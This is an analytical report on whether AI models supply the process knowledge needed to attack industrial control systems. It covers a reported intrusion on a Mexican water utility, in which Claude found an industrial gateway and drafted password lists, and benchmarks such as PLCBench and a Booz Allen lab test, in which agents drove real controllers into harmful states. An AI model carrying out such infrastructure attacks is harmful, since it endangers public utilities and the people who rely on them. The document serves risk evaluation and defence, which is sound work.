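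Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work. One of the victims was the water utility of the Monterrey metropolitan area. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* reports that Dragos analysed 350 artifacts of the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. The attacker used Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and used GPT models mainly to process the stolen data. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 for analysis and summaries and said it had banned the accounts.

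According to Help Net Security, the attacker was looking for data to steal until an interface to the industrial side turned up on the network. Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway, which connects the office network to the control equipment, as a valuable target. It then read the vendor's documentation and made lists of passwords to try. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

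The sources agree on these facts but interpret them differently. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* quotes Rahul Powar, head of the security firm Red Sift, as saying that generative AI is "lowering the barrier to entry almost to zero". Help Net Security argues that a model that can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies "exactly the ingredient that has been rationing this class of attack". Dragos concluded that AI sped up the use of publicly available hacking methods and "made OT more visible to adversaries already operating within IT".

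Dragos's reading fits the facts best. A gateway is a computer with an industrial purpose, and somebody who knows the product can recognise it without knowing anything about pumps, pipes or water. Claude helped the attacker find the gateway to the control system. Help Net Security elsewhere describes engineering knowledge, such as knowing what a compressor will not survive, as the scarce ingredient, but the Monterrey attack never got far enough to require it. If the passwords had worked, the attacker would have faced a water utility's operator screens and controllers, and the case does not show how much Claude would have helped there.

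The case still fits poorly with Cary and Cebul's forecast, because the model helped someone who was not an industrial specialist. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attackers seemed to have no prior experience with industrial targets, but the Dragos analyst it quotes says the adversary had no prior *objective* of that kind. Whoever broke into nine government bodies was also not a beginner, even if AI did much of the work. Nobody knows what the same attacker would have achieved without a model, so the case cannot show how much the model helped.

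### Writing a complete plan

In October 2026 the security company Frenos reported the results of testing ten models on attacks against simulated water and power systems. Headlines said that AI had succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks down the 16,980 tests: 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan, and 576 runs in a simulator.

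According to Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*, Frenos told the models the target, their initial access, the possible actions and the goal. The models only had to arrange the actions into a sequence that led to the goal. Frenos's own researchers then judged whether each plan would have reached its goal in the simulation.

| Models | Share of plans that succeeded |
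|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that Frenos expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will eventually make attacks on power grids easier. Frenos sells security products to the kind of company it is warning. It has not named the models it tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on them.

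The gap between the two groups of commercial models is odd, because the leading models scored within a few points of each other on the questions of Wang and colleagues. Here, some scored three to five times as high as others. One possible explanation is that errors accumulate over a long plan. If a plan needs ten correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time completes about 90 per cent of its plans, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time completes about 35 per cent. Small differences in knowledge or reliability would then produce large differences in complete plans. Another possibility is that some models refused to help with an attack and Frenos counted the refusals as failures. In that case, a low score would reflect a model's safety training more than its knowledge.

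According to Key4biz, Frenos reported coverage, the share of attack paths that a model managed at least once, separately from consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model with high coverage and low consistency can find a path, but not reliably. Coverage matters most to an attacker who can recognise a good plan, because he can ask ten times and keep the best answer, while an attacker without that ability needs consistency. The weaker models would therefore mostly help people who already know something about the subject, which is close to Cary and Cebul's forecast. A model that succeeds nine times in ten could also help a novice.

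But this holds only for the task Frenos set, in which somebody had already listed the possible actions. In a real plant, making that list is a large part of process comprehension. According to Yeni Şafak, Frenos acknowledged that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the study did not show AI finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. There were also far fewer simulator runs than plans. If each run tested one plan, the simulator covered fewer than a quarter of the plans, and the researchers must have judged the rest some other way.

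The study therefore falls between two rows of the table. It tests whether a model can reason about a plant once someone has described it correctly, and the three best models can, at least at the scale of a simulation. Frenos supplied the description, which is site knowledge.

### Can stolen files replace a visit to the plant?

The disagreement is about whether a model can supply the missing knowledge to an intruder who has the plant's files, since nobody thinks a model knows the facts of a plant it has never encountered. Several of the groups that Dragos tracks already have such files, having stolen configuration files and alarm data in 2025.

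The best experimental evidence that such files are powerful comes from the CSET paper. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who trained a machine-learning model of a water treatment testbed using only the records in its historian database. A second program tried random combinations of settings on this model and found 27 that made a simulated tank overflow. Further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the real testbed. Cary and Cebul concluded that one database had been enough for a machine to learn how the system worked and how it could break, and their first recommendation is to protect the historian.

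They still expected only advanced attackers to benefit, because building such a model took expertise. Language models could make that expertise unnecessary. If an intruder can give the historian's records to a chatbot and get the same analysis, the experiment supports Thielemann's position better than their own. Ahmed's study is a first hint that this may be possible, though he did not run the results.

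Those who doubt that a language model can supply the missing knowledge point to what the files don't contain. The testbed in Cary and Cebul's example had no mechanical protection that works without a computer. The tank on the hill does, because its overflow pipe has no electronics. Two tanks that differ only in whether they have an overflow pipe will produce identical records as long as the water never reaches the height of the pipe. No reader could tell from those records which tank would flood the houses below. Ahmed's agents ran into a mild form of this problem. The third agent could not confirm three of the seven rules listed for the first stage, because the records of normal operation contained no case in which they applied.

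A drawing would show the pipe, so an intruder with both drawings and records knows more than one with records alone. The records can also correct the drawings. For example, they should show which unit actually responds to the control loop that the vinyl acetate plant's documents described wrongly. Comparing thousands of tags with hundreds of pages is tedious for a person, but a language model can do it at length. A historian that covers many years will also contain old trips and upsets, which show how the plant behaves outside its normal range.

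Some facts would remain out of reach, like the sticking switch, the valve somebody replaced last month, what leaves the vinyl acetate reactor where there is no analyser, and what the night operator does when the alarm sounds. An attacker can only learn these from people or the running plant, or guess them. Guessing sometimes works. Cary and Cebul point out that part of the malware behind the 2016 Kyiv blackout searched for and guessed the names of devices its authors had not been able to identify in advance.

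The two sides disagree most about how much these remaining facts matter, which also depends on the attacker's aim. Krotofil and colleagues consider reconstructing the particular plant the hardest stage of an attack, while Thielemann expects a determined amateur to learn enough from drawings and manuals. The experiments that favour her view used small water testbeds with complete records, and much of the evidence for the opposite view comes from a simulated chemical plant and another small water testbed. Neither side has shown how many of the decisive facts about a working refinery are in its files.

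## What have AI agents done when given a controller and a process?

An intruder can learn things from a running plant that its files leave out, such as how fast a tank fills after a valve closes. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can do the same. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and choose its next step without a person's help. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) connected agents to real controllers running simulated processes and told them to push each process into a harmful state and hold it there. The best agent usually succeeded, but it is less clear how much it had to understand to do so.

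### Real controllers, simulated plants

PLCBench is a hardware-in-the-loop test that connects commercial controllers from four manufacturers to a computer simulation of a plant. The simulation calculates how the process behaves, sends sensor readings to the controller and receives its commands, so the test cannot damage equipment or hurt anyone.

There were four processes, each with its own protective logic: a single tank, a heater, a vessel where both level and temperature matter, and a set of four connected tanks. The harmful goal was to raise the level too high in the single tank, the temperature too high in the heater, and both at once in the vessel. In the connected tanks, the goal was to make one tank too full while another stayed at a normal-looking level.

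Zhou and colleagues combined each of four controllers with each of four processes to make 16 small plants. They ran five models three times on each plant, for 240 runs in total. Three of the models were American (OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7). Each run was limited to an hour and 100 actions, and the average run took about half an hour.

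In the test, an agent had access to the controller but lacked much of the site knowledge. It started with the controller's network address, a short description of the process, a limited live view of it and the harmful goal. It did not have the control program, the list that links the controller's numbered points to pumps and heaters, or instructions for communicating with that make of controller.

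Before giving the agents a plant, Zhou and colleagues ran it for an hour without interference to make sure that it stayed normal. They also required a script written with full knowledge of the plant to reach the harmful state. No agent therefore failed because its task was impossible, but the test included only plants already known to have a harmful state that an attacker could reach through the controller. The instructions told the agents that the task was achievable, that they should not give up, and that they should learn about the plant through small, careful experiments.

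The team scored each run from records of the network traffic, the values that the controller accepted and the state of the simulated process, rather than from the agents' claims. It kept these records where the agents could not access them. Fixed rules determined which of six markers each run had reached, and the agents never saw the markers.

| Marker | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
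| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Got the controller to accept a changed value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 |
| Disturbed the process for several seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for half a minute | 75 |

Of the 240 runs, 137 (57.1 per cent) changed a value that mattered to the process, and 75 of those (54.7 per cent) held the harmful state, for an overall rate of 31.3 per cent. Because the test assumes access, the 57.1 and 54.7 per cent shares correspond roughly to the last two factors in the formula for P(damage), with a harmful state in place of damage.

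### Two places where runs failed

Most failures happened either before the agent could read anything from the controller (98 runs) or after it had changed a relevant value (62 runs). Five runs failed in between.

The early failures depended mainly on the controller, not the process. Agents read data in 118 of 120 runs on two of the controllers but in only 24 of 120 on the other two, although the processes and goals were the same. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read anything from the two harder controllers. The other models lacked knowledge of a particular product and its communication software, and an attacker could also get that knowledge from a manual or a specialist.

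A side experiment supports this. Zhou and colleagues removed the communication problem by replacing the four controllers with a software controller that had a single, common interface, and ran 60 more attempts. The share of attempts that changed a relevant value rose from 57 to 100 per cent, while the share that held the harmful state stayed at about half (30 of 60).

Zhou and colleagues counted refusals to take part as failures, which could make some models look less capable than they are. Refusals cannot explain most of the failures on the controller that every agent found but few could read, because 40 of the 48 runs that stopped there used all 100 actions.

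The later failures do depend on the process. The table below covers only runs in which the agent had already changed a relevant value, and shows how many times it then held the process in the harmful state.

| Process | GPT 5.5 | The other four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Single tank | 9 of 11 | 16 of 23 |
| Heater | 10 of 10 | 10 of 26 |
| Level and temperature together | 11 of 11 | 8 of 23 |
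| Four connected tanks | 8 of 8 | 3 of 25 |

For the four weaker models, success fell from 70 per cent on the single tank to 12 per cent on the connected tanks, where a pump that fills one tank also affects others. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it had changed a relevant value, but held the harmful state in only five. Disturbing a process is much easier than bringing it to a chosen state and keeping it there while the control loop counteracts the changes.

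GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs (79 per cent), against 19 per cent for the other models. It changed a relevant value in 40 runs and held the harmful state in all but two of them. Both of those failures were on the simplest process, so the difficulty of the process does not explain them. GPT 5.5 was about 1.6 times as likely as the other models to change a relevant value and, once it had, 2.5 times as likely to hold the harmful state. Most of its lead therefore came from holding that state, which is the part of the task that depends on the process.

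The second share, 54.7 per cent, covers only the runs that changed a relevant value, so a different mix of controllers would give a different figure. On the two easier controllers, 58 of 114 such runs (51 per cent) held the harmful state. On the two harder controllers, 17 of 23 did (74 per cent). The share was higher there because the harder controllers filtered out the weaker models, and GPT 5.5 accounted for 16 of the 23 runs.

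The 240 runs also carry less information than 240 independent trials would, since three attempts by the same model on the same plant tend to end alike. All three attempts failed in 42 of the 80 combinations of model and plant, and all three succeeded in 12. GPT 5.5 succeeded at least once on all 16 plants, but succeeded in all three attempts on only nine. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this grouping when they calculated an uncertainty range of 67 to 92 per cent for GPT 5.5's success rate.

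### More readings, more success

In the most useful experiment for judging process comprehension, Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, changing only what the agents could see. These runs used the two easier controllers and every process except the single tank. The agents could see intermediate quantities, such as the flow into a vessel, as well as the state of the control loop and summaries of the recent past. They still had no control program and no list linking points to equipment.

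| | Limited view | Fuller view |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 86 | 89 |
| Held the harmful state | 38 | 57 |
| Share of runs with a relevant change that held the harmful state | 44.2% | 64.0% |

GPT 5.5 held the harmful state in all 18 of its runs with each view, so the gain came from the other four models. All four improved, and together they went from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. Kimi K2.7 rose from four successes in 18 runs to ten, and DeepSeek V4 Pro from one to six.

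Once these weaker models could operate the controller, they were evidently held back partly by a lack of information about the process. This fits the claim that understanding the process raises the odds of damage but is not strictly necessary. GPT 5.5 seems to have worked out from the limited view what the others had to be shown, perhaps because it knew more about how such processes behave or ran better experiments.

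The fuller view may instead have made trial and error more efficient. An agent that gets better feedback can reach a target without understanding why its changes work. The scoring cannot distinguish trial and error from understanding, because Zhou and colleagues designed the markers to record where a change landed and what the process did. They draw no conclusion about what the agent understood.

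The gain also varied by process. Successes rose from 13 to 24 out of 30 in the vessel with both level and temperature, but only from 9 to 12 in the connected tanks, where GPT 5.5 accounted for six of the 12. Seeing all four levels did not help much if a model could not work out how the tanks affected each other.

The improvement is probably real, but it is based on few cases. Grouping the weaker models' runs by model, controller and process gives 24 groups of three. Twelve groups improved, one got worse and eleven stayed the same, which would be unlikely by chance. But the groups are not independent, because they share four models, three processes and two controllers. Zhou and colleagues chose the two controllers because agents had already managed to read data from them, and they describe the result as an association. The percentages in the last row of the table again leave out runs that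 did not get far enough, but this matters less here than it did in the comparison across controllers, because nearly every run did. Over all 90 runs, success rose from 42 to 63 per cent.

### Can an agent recover site knowledge by experiment?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers once needed full knowledge of a specific target before an attack, but that this knowledge is becoming "information that capable agents can recover through interaction".

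Their results support part of this. GPT 5.5 had no documents about the plants, but it found points that moved the process on all 16. An intruder would normally need a commented control program or a list of tags to do that. Even the technique in *PCaaD* could not tell which physical quantity a number stood for, but an agent that can change the number and watch the process has a way to find out.

But the agents had much less to find out than a real intruder would. The largest simulated plant had four tanks and two pumps, all run by one controller. The vinyl acetate factory that Krotofil and colleagues studied in simulation was far larger and more interconnected. PLCBench did not require agents to decide which of many control loops deserved attention.

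The agents also did not have to decide what would be harmful, because their instructions described the process and stated the goal as a process condition, such as a temperature to exceed. Choosing a damage scenario is a separate skill, which the engineers who overlooked the clogged pipes at the cookie factory lacked. In PLCBench, somebody had already chosen the scenario and checked that it was physically possible.

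The 31.3 per cent is the rate at which agents reached states that Zhou and colleagues had defined as harmful, and those states fell well short of damage. The goals were either just short of the limits that triggered the protective logic or combinations of values that the logic did not check. This is a useful warning for engineers, since separate safety limits on each variable can miss a dangerous combination. But a tank that is too full for half a minute may not have spilled anything, and the team did not study equipment damage, effects on the rest of a plant or the response of operators.

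There were also no human engineers or novices attempting the same tasks for comparison, and no program trying values at random. Random values would rarely have produced the uneven state of the connected tanks, but they might have overfilled the single tank fairly often. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues found that an attacker who picked a sensor at random could usually shut down their simulated factories.

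### A failed attempt cost almost nothing

An agent that guessed wrong lost one of its 100 actions and a little time. If the protective logic intervened, the process recovered and the agent could try again. If the process left the harmful state before half a minute had passed, the count started over. A success still counted if the process later recovered. The team limited how fast agents could send requests and forbade them to stop or reprogram the controller, but those rules protected the test equipment and did not imitate a plant's defences.

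The agents learned by experimenting on the live process, which Krotofil and colleagues expected to give an intruder away, but no operator was watching in the main experiment. Among the runs that reached each step, the median was the 18th action for first changing a relevant value and the 42nd for completing the harmful state. These medians cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that a successful agent typically spent about twenty actions testing and observing the process.

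Suppose each of 20 such actions carries a 5 per cent chance that an operator notices and intervenes. The chance of completing all 20 without intervention is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent per action, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time in the laboratory could therefore be a poor attacker at a closely monitored plant.

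Trips would also set an agent back more at a real plant than in PLCBench, where the protective logic released the process once it had returned to a safe range. A real plant often stays shut down until people find the cause and restart it, so an agent might get one attempt instead of dozens. Forty runs disturbed the process but never held it in the harmful state. At a real plant, each of those runs would have alerted the staff and might have ended in a shutdown.

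Not every attacker needs to avoid detection, because some want to be noticed and many plants have little monitoring. PLCBench's conditions are more realistic than they first appear for a small waterworks where nobody looks at the screen until morning.

### A robot arm in Virginia

On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen published the test in which a model identified a protective relay as critical for safety. The test covers more of an intrusion than PLCBench but less of the process. The company's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. Booz Allen used two unnamed advanced models from leading providers, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site. The operators gave the models the network's boundaries and general directions, but no source code or technical documents.

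The models met all eight goals that Booz Allen set. Help Net Security reports that in one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, an agent found the robot arm, gained administrator rights, worked out the arm's protected zones and movement limits, and moved it. The models also recovered from mistakes. One changed an operator display, but nothing happened in the control room. It found that it had edited the wrong version and corrected the error.

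According to Infocom, the models had to get human approval before every attempt to exploit a weakness and every action with a physical effect, so the test did not show what they would have done unsupervised. Neither account gives the number of attempts made at each goal, so eight out of eight is not a success rate. Booz Allen calls the results preliminary.

Some defences worked for a while, but the models often found another way. Firewalls and network separation slowed or blocked certain actions, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

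Moving a robot arm shows that a model can reach and operate a machine. Doing so takes some knowledge of the product, and the agent that found the arm's limits of movement also learned something about that installation. But the published accounts describe no process that counteracted the models' actions, as a control loop does when somebody tries to overfill a tank, and no goal that required the models to work out which movement would harm the factory. The closest they came to process knowledge was recognising the importance of the relay. The main finding is that the models save time. Help Net Security writes that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists and days. But an attacker who gets to the controls sooner still needs to know what to do with them.

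### Substations without electricity

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on longer simulated attacks, including Cooling Tower, which has an industrial target. Zhou and colleagues distinguish PLCBench from these tests, which they say mainly require an agent to complete objectives in a simulated network and do not require it to sustain a physical effect through different makes of real controller. Completing such a test would show that a model could carry out an intrusion, which is mostly evidence about access and control.

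*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) has 81 tasks in a narrower setting, digital substations, where power lines meet and protective devices communicate over a network. In 30 tasks the model answers questions about configuration files from real equipment, in another 30 it answers questions about recordings of network traffic, and in the other 21 it has to operate a simulated device. Of the five models tested, GPT-5.1 was the strongest and GPT-5 nano the weakest.

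Unlike exam questions, the configuration tasks test whether a model can read a site's own documents. A model might have to find which protective functions a device performs, or compare two versions of a file and spot an unauthorised change. With purpose-built tools, four of the five models got at least 94 per cent of these tasks right. This is good evidence that models can extract site knowledge from orderly files. However, substation files follow an international standard with fixed names, and an old waterworks with half-commented programs would be a harder test.

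The tools mattered most in the live tasks. They are ready-made functions that handle a substation's communication protocols, so the model does not have to write its own. GPT-5.1 completed 60 per cent of the live tasks without them and 98 per cent with them. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 went from 26 to 82 per cent. The overall averages that Keppler and colleagues give (58 per cent without tools and 78 with them) do not match their results for each model, which average 65 and 83, but the gain is similar, at 20 percentage points and 18 respectively.

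Agents in PLCBench had the same problem with the two harder controllers. In both studies, models that knew a lot about industrial systems failed because they could not form requests that the equipment would accept. A shared interface or a set of tools largely solved this. Such tools only have to be written once, so this problem is likely to shrink faster than the lack of process knowledge.

CritBench includes no physical process. When an agent opened a circuit breaker, a program changed a stored value and the evaluator checked it. In a real grid, the consequences would depend on whether other lines could carry the load, how the protective devices reacted and what the utility's staff did to restore power. If Dragos is right about the 2016 attack on Kyiv, the attackers had planned for the protective devices and the staff's response, which no CritBench task requires a model to do.

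## How can an assessment measure the knowledge a model adds?

An AI agent that holds a simulated tank at a harmful level may succeed because of what the model knows about tanks, what it knows about controllers and networks, or what the testers told it. Published tests rarely separate these. PLCBench gave its agents a harmful goal already shown to be reachable, and Frenos listed the possible actions for its models. To measure process comprehension, testers have to hold hacking skill and guidance constant so that only process knowledge varies.

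Assessors can take hacking skill out of the result by starting every attempt with working access to the controls, through a labelled operator screen or a software controller with a simple interface, so that nobody fails because of an unfamiliar protocol. Such a test measures only the last factor of the formula, P(damage | control), and leaves access and control to ordinary hacking tests. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend concentrating measurements on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain from AI could soon lead to more successful attacks.

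Guidance is harder to control because testers can give it away in conversation. A tester who suggests another look at the pump has revealed knowledge of the site. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a clear standard for when observers may step in and how they avoid influencing the result. For a control-system test, that would mean one written brief for everyone, observers who answer questions only about broken equipment, and a log of everything they say. Approval rules like Booz Allen's, which required a person to agree to every action with a physical effect, can also give away information, because a refusal may indicate to the model that the action mattered.

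Three instruments fit this design, and they measure different things.

| Instrument | Who does the task | What the testers change | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tasks | The model alone | Nothing, since they compare its analysis with that of engineers | What process knowledge the model has |
| Information ablation | The model, working as an agent | The description, documents and goal that it receives | Which gaps the model fills by itself |
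| Uplift trial | People | Whether they have the model | How much people gain from it |

### Proxy tasks from safety engineering

A safety engineer reviewing a new plant and an attacker planning to damage it both need to know what could go wrong and what would stop it. A safety review is therefore a good proxy task, meaning a harmless task that requires the same knowledge as a harmful one. The reviewer has to identify dangerous states, but not explain how to cause them through the controls.

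The process industries have carried out such reviews since the 1970s using hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a method that now has an international standard. As *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains, a team goes through the plant part by part and looks for deviations in its main parameters, such as temperature, pressure and flow, by combining each parameter with a guide word such as "more", "less" or "no". For the hilltop tank, "more" and "level" give an overfull tank. The team then writes down the deviation's possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards, in this case the switch at the rim and the overflow pipe.

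Testers would invent a plant, draw it and write its manual. They would then ask process engineers and the model to analyse the plant from the same documents. Suppose the engineers list 40 deviations that matter, and the model lists 60, of which 28 match. The model has found 70 per cent of the engineers' items, but only 47 per cent of its own items are on their list.

Some of the other 32 may be real hazards that the engineers missed. According to the HAZOP–UML paper, a study's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and teamwork, and its results may be questionable if its limits are poorly defined. So the engineers' list can't serve as an answer key. It would be better to have two teams analyse the plant separately. If they agree on 75 per cent of the items, a model that matches 70 per cent has done almost as well as a second team of engineers. Other engineers can then judge whether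 the extra items are real, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

The score also depends on what counts as a match. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends work on models' reasoning, among other things, to make their HAZOP studies more reliable. Comparing wording alone would not reveal poor reasoning, because a worksheet can use all the right words and still describe something that could not happen.

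In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the judge, but they gave it reference answers and checked its verdicts against those of experts. Their 3,000 cases come from the car industry. The nine models they tested often described a hazard plausibly but misjudged the risk, frequently because they were wrong about controllability, which is whether the driver could still prevent harm. At a plant, the equivalent is whether an operator has time to reopen an outlet, which often determines whether the result is a logged alarm or a spill. Testers should therefore score the consequences and safeguards separately from the list of deviations, because a model that does well only on the list may know little more than the vocabulary of safety engineering.

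The engineers' failure to notice the clogged pipes at the cookie factory suggests that an assessment should also score equipment damage separately from financial loss. A reviewer's list might contain many items that cost a company money but few that break its equipment, and an overall score would hide the difference.

### Taking information away

Researchers can find out what a component contributes by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. The same method works for information. A tester of process comprehension can supply or withhold a description of the process, the plant's documents, and the objective, meaning the harmful state that the agent should reach.

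PLCBench included a small experiment of this kind, in which the weaker agents succeeded more often when they could see more of the process. But its agents always received a description and an objective, and never the control program. Supplying or withholding each of these three inputs gives eight combinations. The table shows five of them, with invented success rates.

| Description | Documents | Objective | Success |
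|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | 60% |
| Withheld | Supplied | Supplied | 55% |
| Supplied | Withheld | Supplied | 50% |
| Withheld | Withheld | Supplied | 15% |
| Supplied | Supplied | Withheld | 20% |

The fourth row shows that the description and the documents matter a great deal, but each can replace the other, so removing only one at a time makes neither seem to matter much. In the last row, the agent knows the plant but has to choose the damage scenario itself, which it usually fails to do. To score that condition, engineers would have to agree beforehand on which states count as harmful and where each belongs on the four-step scale.

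The tester can also divide up the documents, because Green and colleagues found that no single device in their testbed held complete information about the process. One agent might get the operator screen and another the control program without its comments. Another version could contain one deliberate mistake, such as a wrongly described control loop like the one in the vinyl acetate plant's documents. An agent that notices the mistake when the process responds in the wrong place is doing more than repeating what it read.

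Refusals can distort an ablation. A model may refuse to help when told a harmful goal but cooperate when the goal is withheld, so withholding it could raise the success rate even though the agent has less information. Testers can avoid this by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or at least report refusals separately for each condition.

Before attributing a failure to the agent, testers need to know that the task was possible. Zhou and colleagues repeated their checks whenever a change to the controller's program, the simulated process or the scoring could affect the experiment. They also discarded and reran attempts that failed because of a laboratory fault. Their 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time. At that pace, testing eight conditions on 12 plants with three attempts each, or 288 runs, would take about 140 hours. Attempts by one model on one plant tend to have similar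 outcomes, so adding a few plants would be more informative than adding many attempts.

### A trial with people

Neither instrument measures how much the model would help a person. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much more successful a person is with an AI model than without it. They can't test the same person both ways on the same task, because the first attempt teaches that person about the plant. Instead, they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups.

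The participants should be intrusion specialists without process training, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. A short test before the trial would confirm that they lack process knowledge. Everybody would start with control of the same simulated plant and receive the same brief, but only one group would have the model. A reference group of process engineers would attempt the same task without the model.

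The reference group of engineers helps show how large the model's effect is. Suppose that 10 per cent of the specialists succeed without the model and 30 per cent with it, while 50 per cent of the engineers succeed. The model has closed half of the gap between specialists and engineers, since (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5. If only 12 per cent of the engineers succeed, the plant is too hard, or success depends on something that process training doesn't teach. Testers with a larger budget could also give the model to some engineers, to test Cary and Cebul's forecast that machine learning mostly helps those who are already good.

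Biology researchers have used such expert comparisons. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on written and computer-based tasks, and those with a model beat experts on several benchmarks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and reports a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy for what appears to be the same study.

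The result in a physical laboratory was very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models for eight weeks on tasks that model the making of a virus. Of those with models, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trial of process comprehension should therefore include a process that responds to what participants do, because good written answers may not work when applied to one.

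### How many people it takes

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that the trial should detect. Power is the chance that a trial detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where there is none, split between both directions (the two-sided 5 per cent level). For success rates p₁ without the model and p₂ with it, and their average p, the number of people in each group (or arm) is about

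n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For success rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the average is 20 per cent and the formula gives

n = (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)² / 0.04 ≈ 61.6

So the trial needs 62 specialists in each arm, 124 in total, plus the engineers. With Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that suits small counts, it would need just over 70 in each arm.

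| Success without the model | Success with it | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |

If a model tripled the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, a trial with 15 people in each group would have only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting the effect. On average, 1.5 people would succeed without the model and 4.5 with it. If one person succeeds without it, at least seven must succeed with it for the difference to be significant under Fisher's test. For the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the model would have to raise the success rate from 10 to almost 65 per cent.

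People may mistake a null result from a small trial for good news. Suppose two of 15 participants succeed in each arm. The estimated uplift is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −26 to +26 percentage points, so the trial has not ruled out a 20-point gain. Small trials are common. The studies in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* table that found no significant uplift include one with 15 teams or "cells", one with 30 experts in three arms and a laboratory trial with eight people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such evaluations, asks evaluators to say what their experiment did and did not have the power to detect.

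Even a large trial can fail this way if its designers misjudge how hard the task is. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people an arm because they expected 18.8 per cent to succeed without a model and 40.4 per cent with one. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rates were so much lower that the team later calculated the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The third row of the table shows the same problem for process comprehension. If success rates are half of what the designers expected, detecting a threefold gain takes 141 people an arm instead of 62. A pilot with a dozen people on each plant would show whether the task is nearly impossible or trivial.

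Specialists are scarce and expensive, and a crossover trial gets more data from each one by having everyone attempt one plant with the model and another without it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help in repairing software, used this design, and a power calculation done beforehand set a target of 60 people for a medium-sized effect. In the example with 10 and 30 per cent, a crossover would need about 65 people in total if each person's two results were unrelated, and fewer if the same people tended to succeed both times.

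However, people who learn from the model how tanks behave in the first attempt would still know it in the second, when they no longer have the model. They would then do better in the second attempt, and the trial would underestimate the uplift. Using two quite different plants, such as a refrigeration system and a distillation column, would reduce this carry-over, and comparing people who had the model in the first attempt with those who had it in the second would help detect it. Testers who still find carry-over should rely on the first attempts alone, which would again require 124 people.

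Recording stages also gives more information about each participant. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although they did not finish the core tasks more often. Aguirre and colleagues gave hacking challenges to 157 people, half of whom had AI, and found that novices gained most on the early questions of an attack chain, a pattern they call "onboarding" uplift. On the easiest chain, the model raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for people with technical backgrounds, but the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant.

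For process comprehension, the stages might be finding the relevant part of the plant, naming a harmful state it can reach, moving the process towards that state and holding it there. Testers should declare the last stage as the main outcome before the trial starts, so that they can't later choose whichever stage shows the result they hoped for.

### Plants that no model has read about

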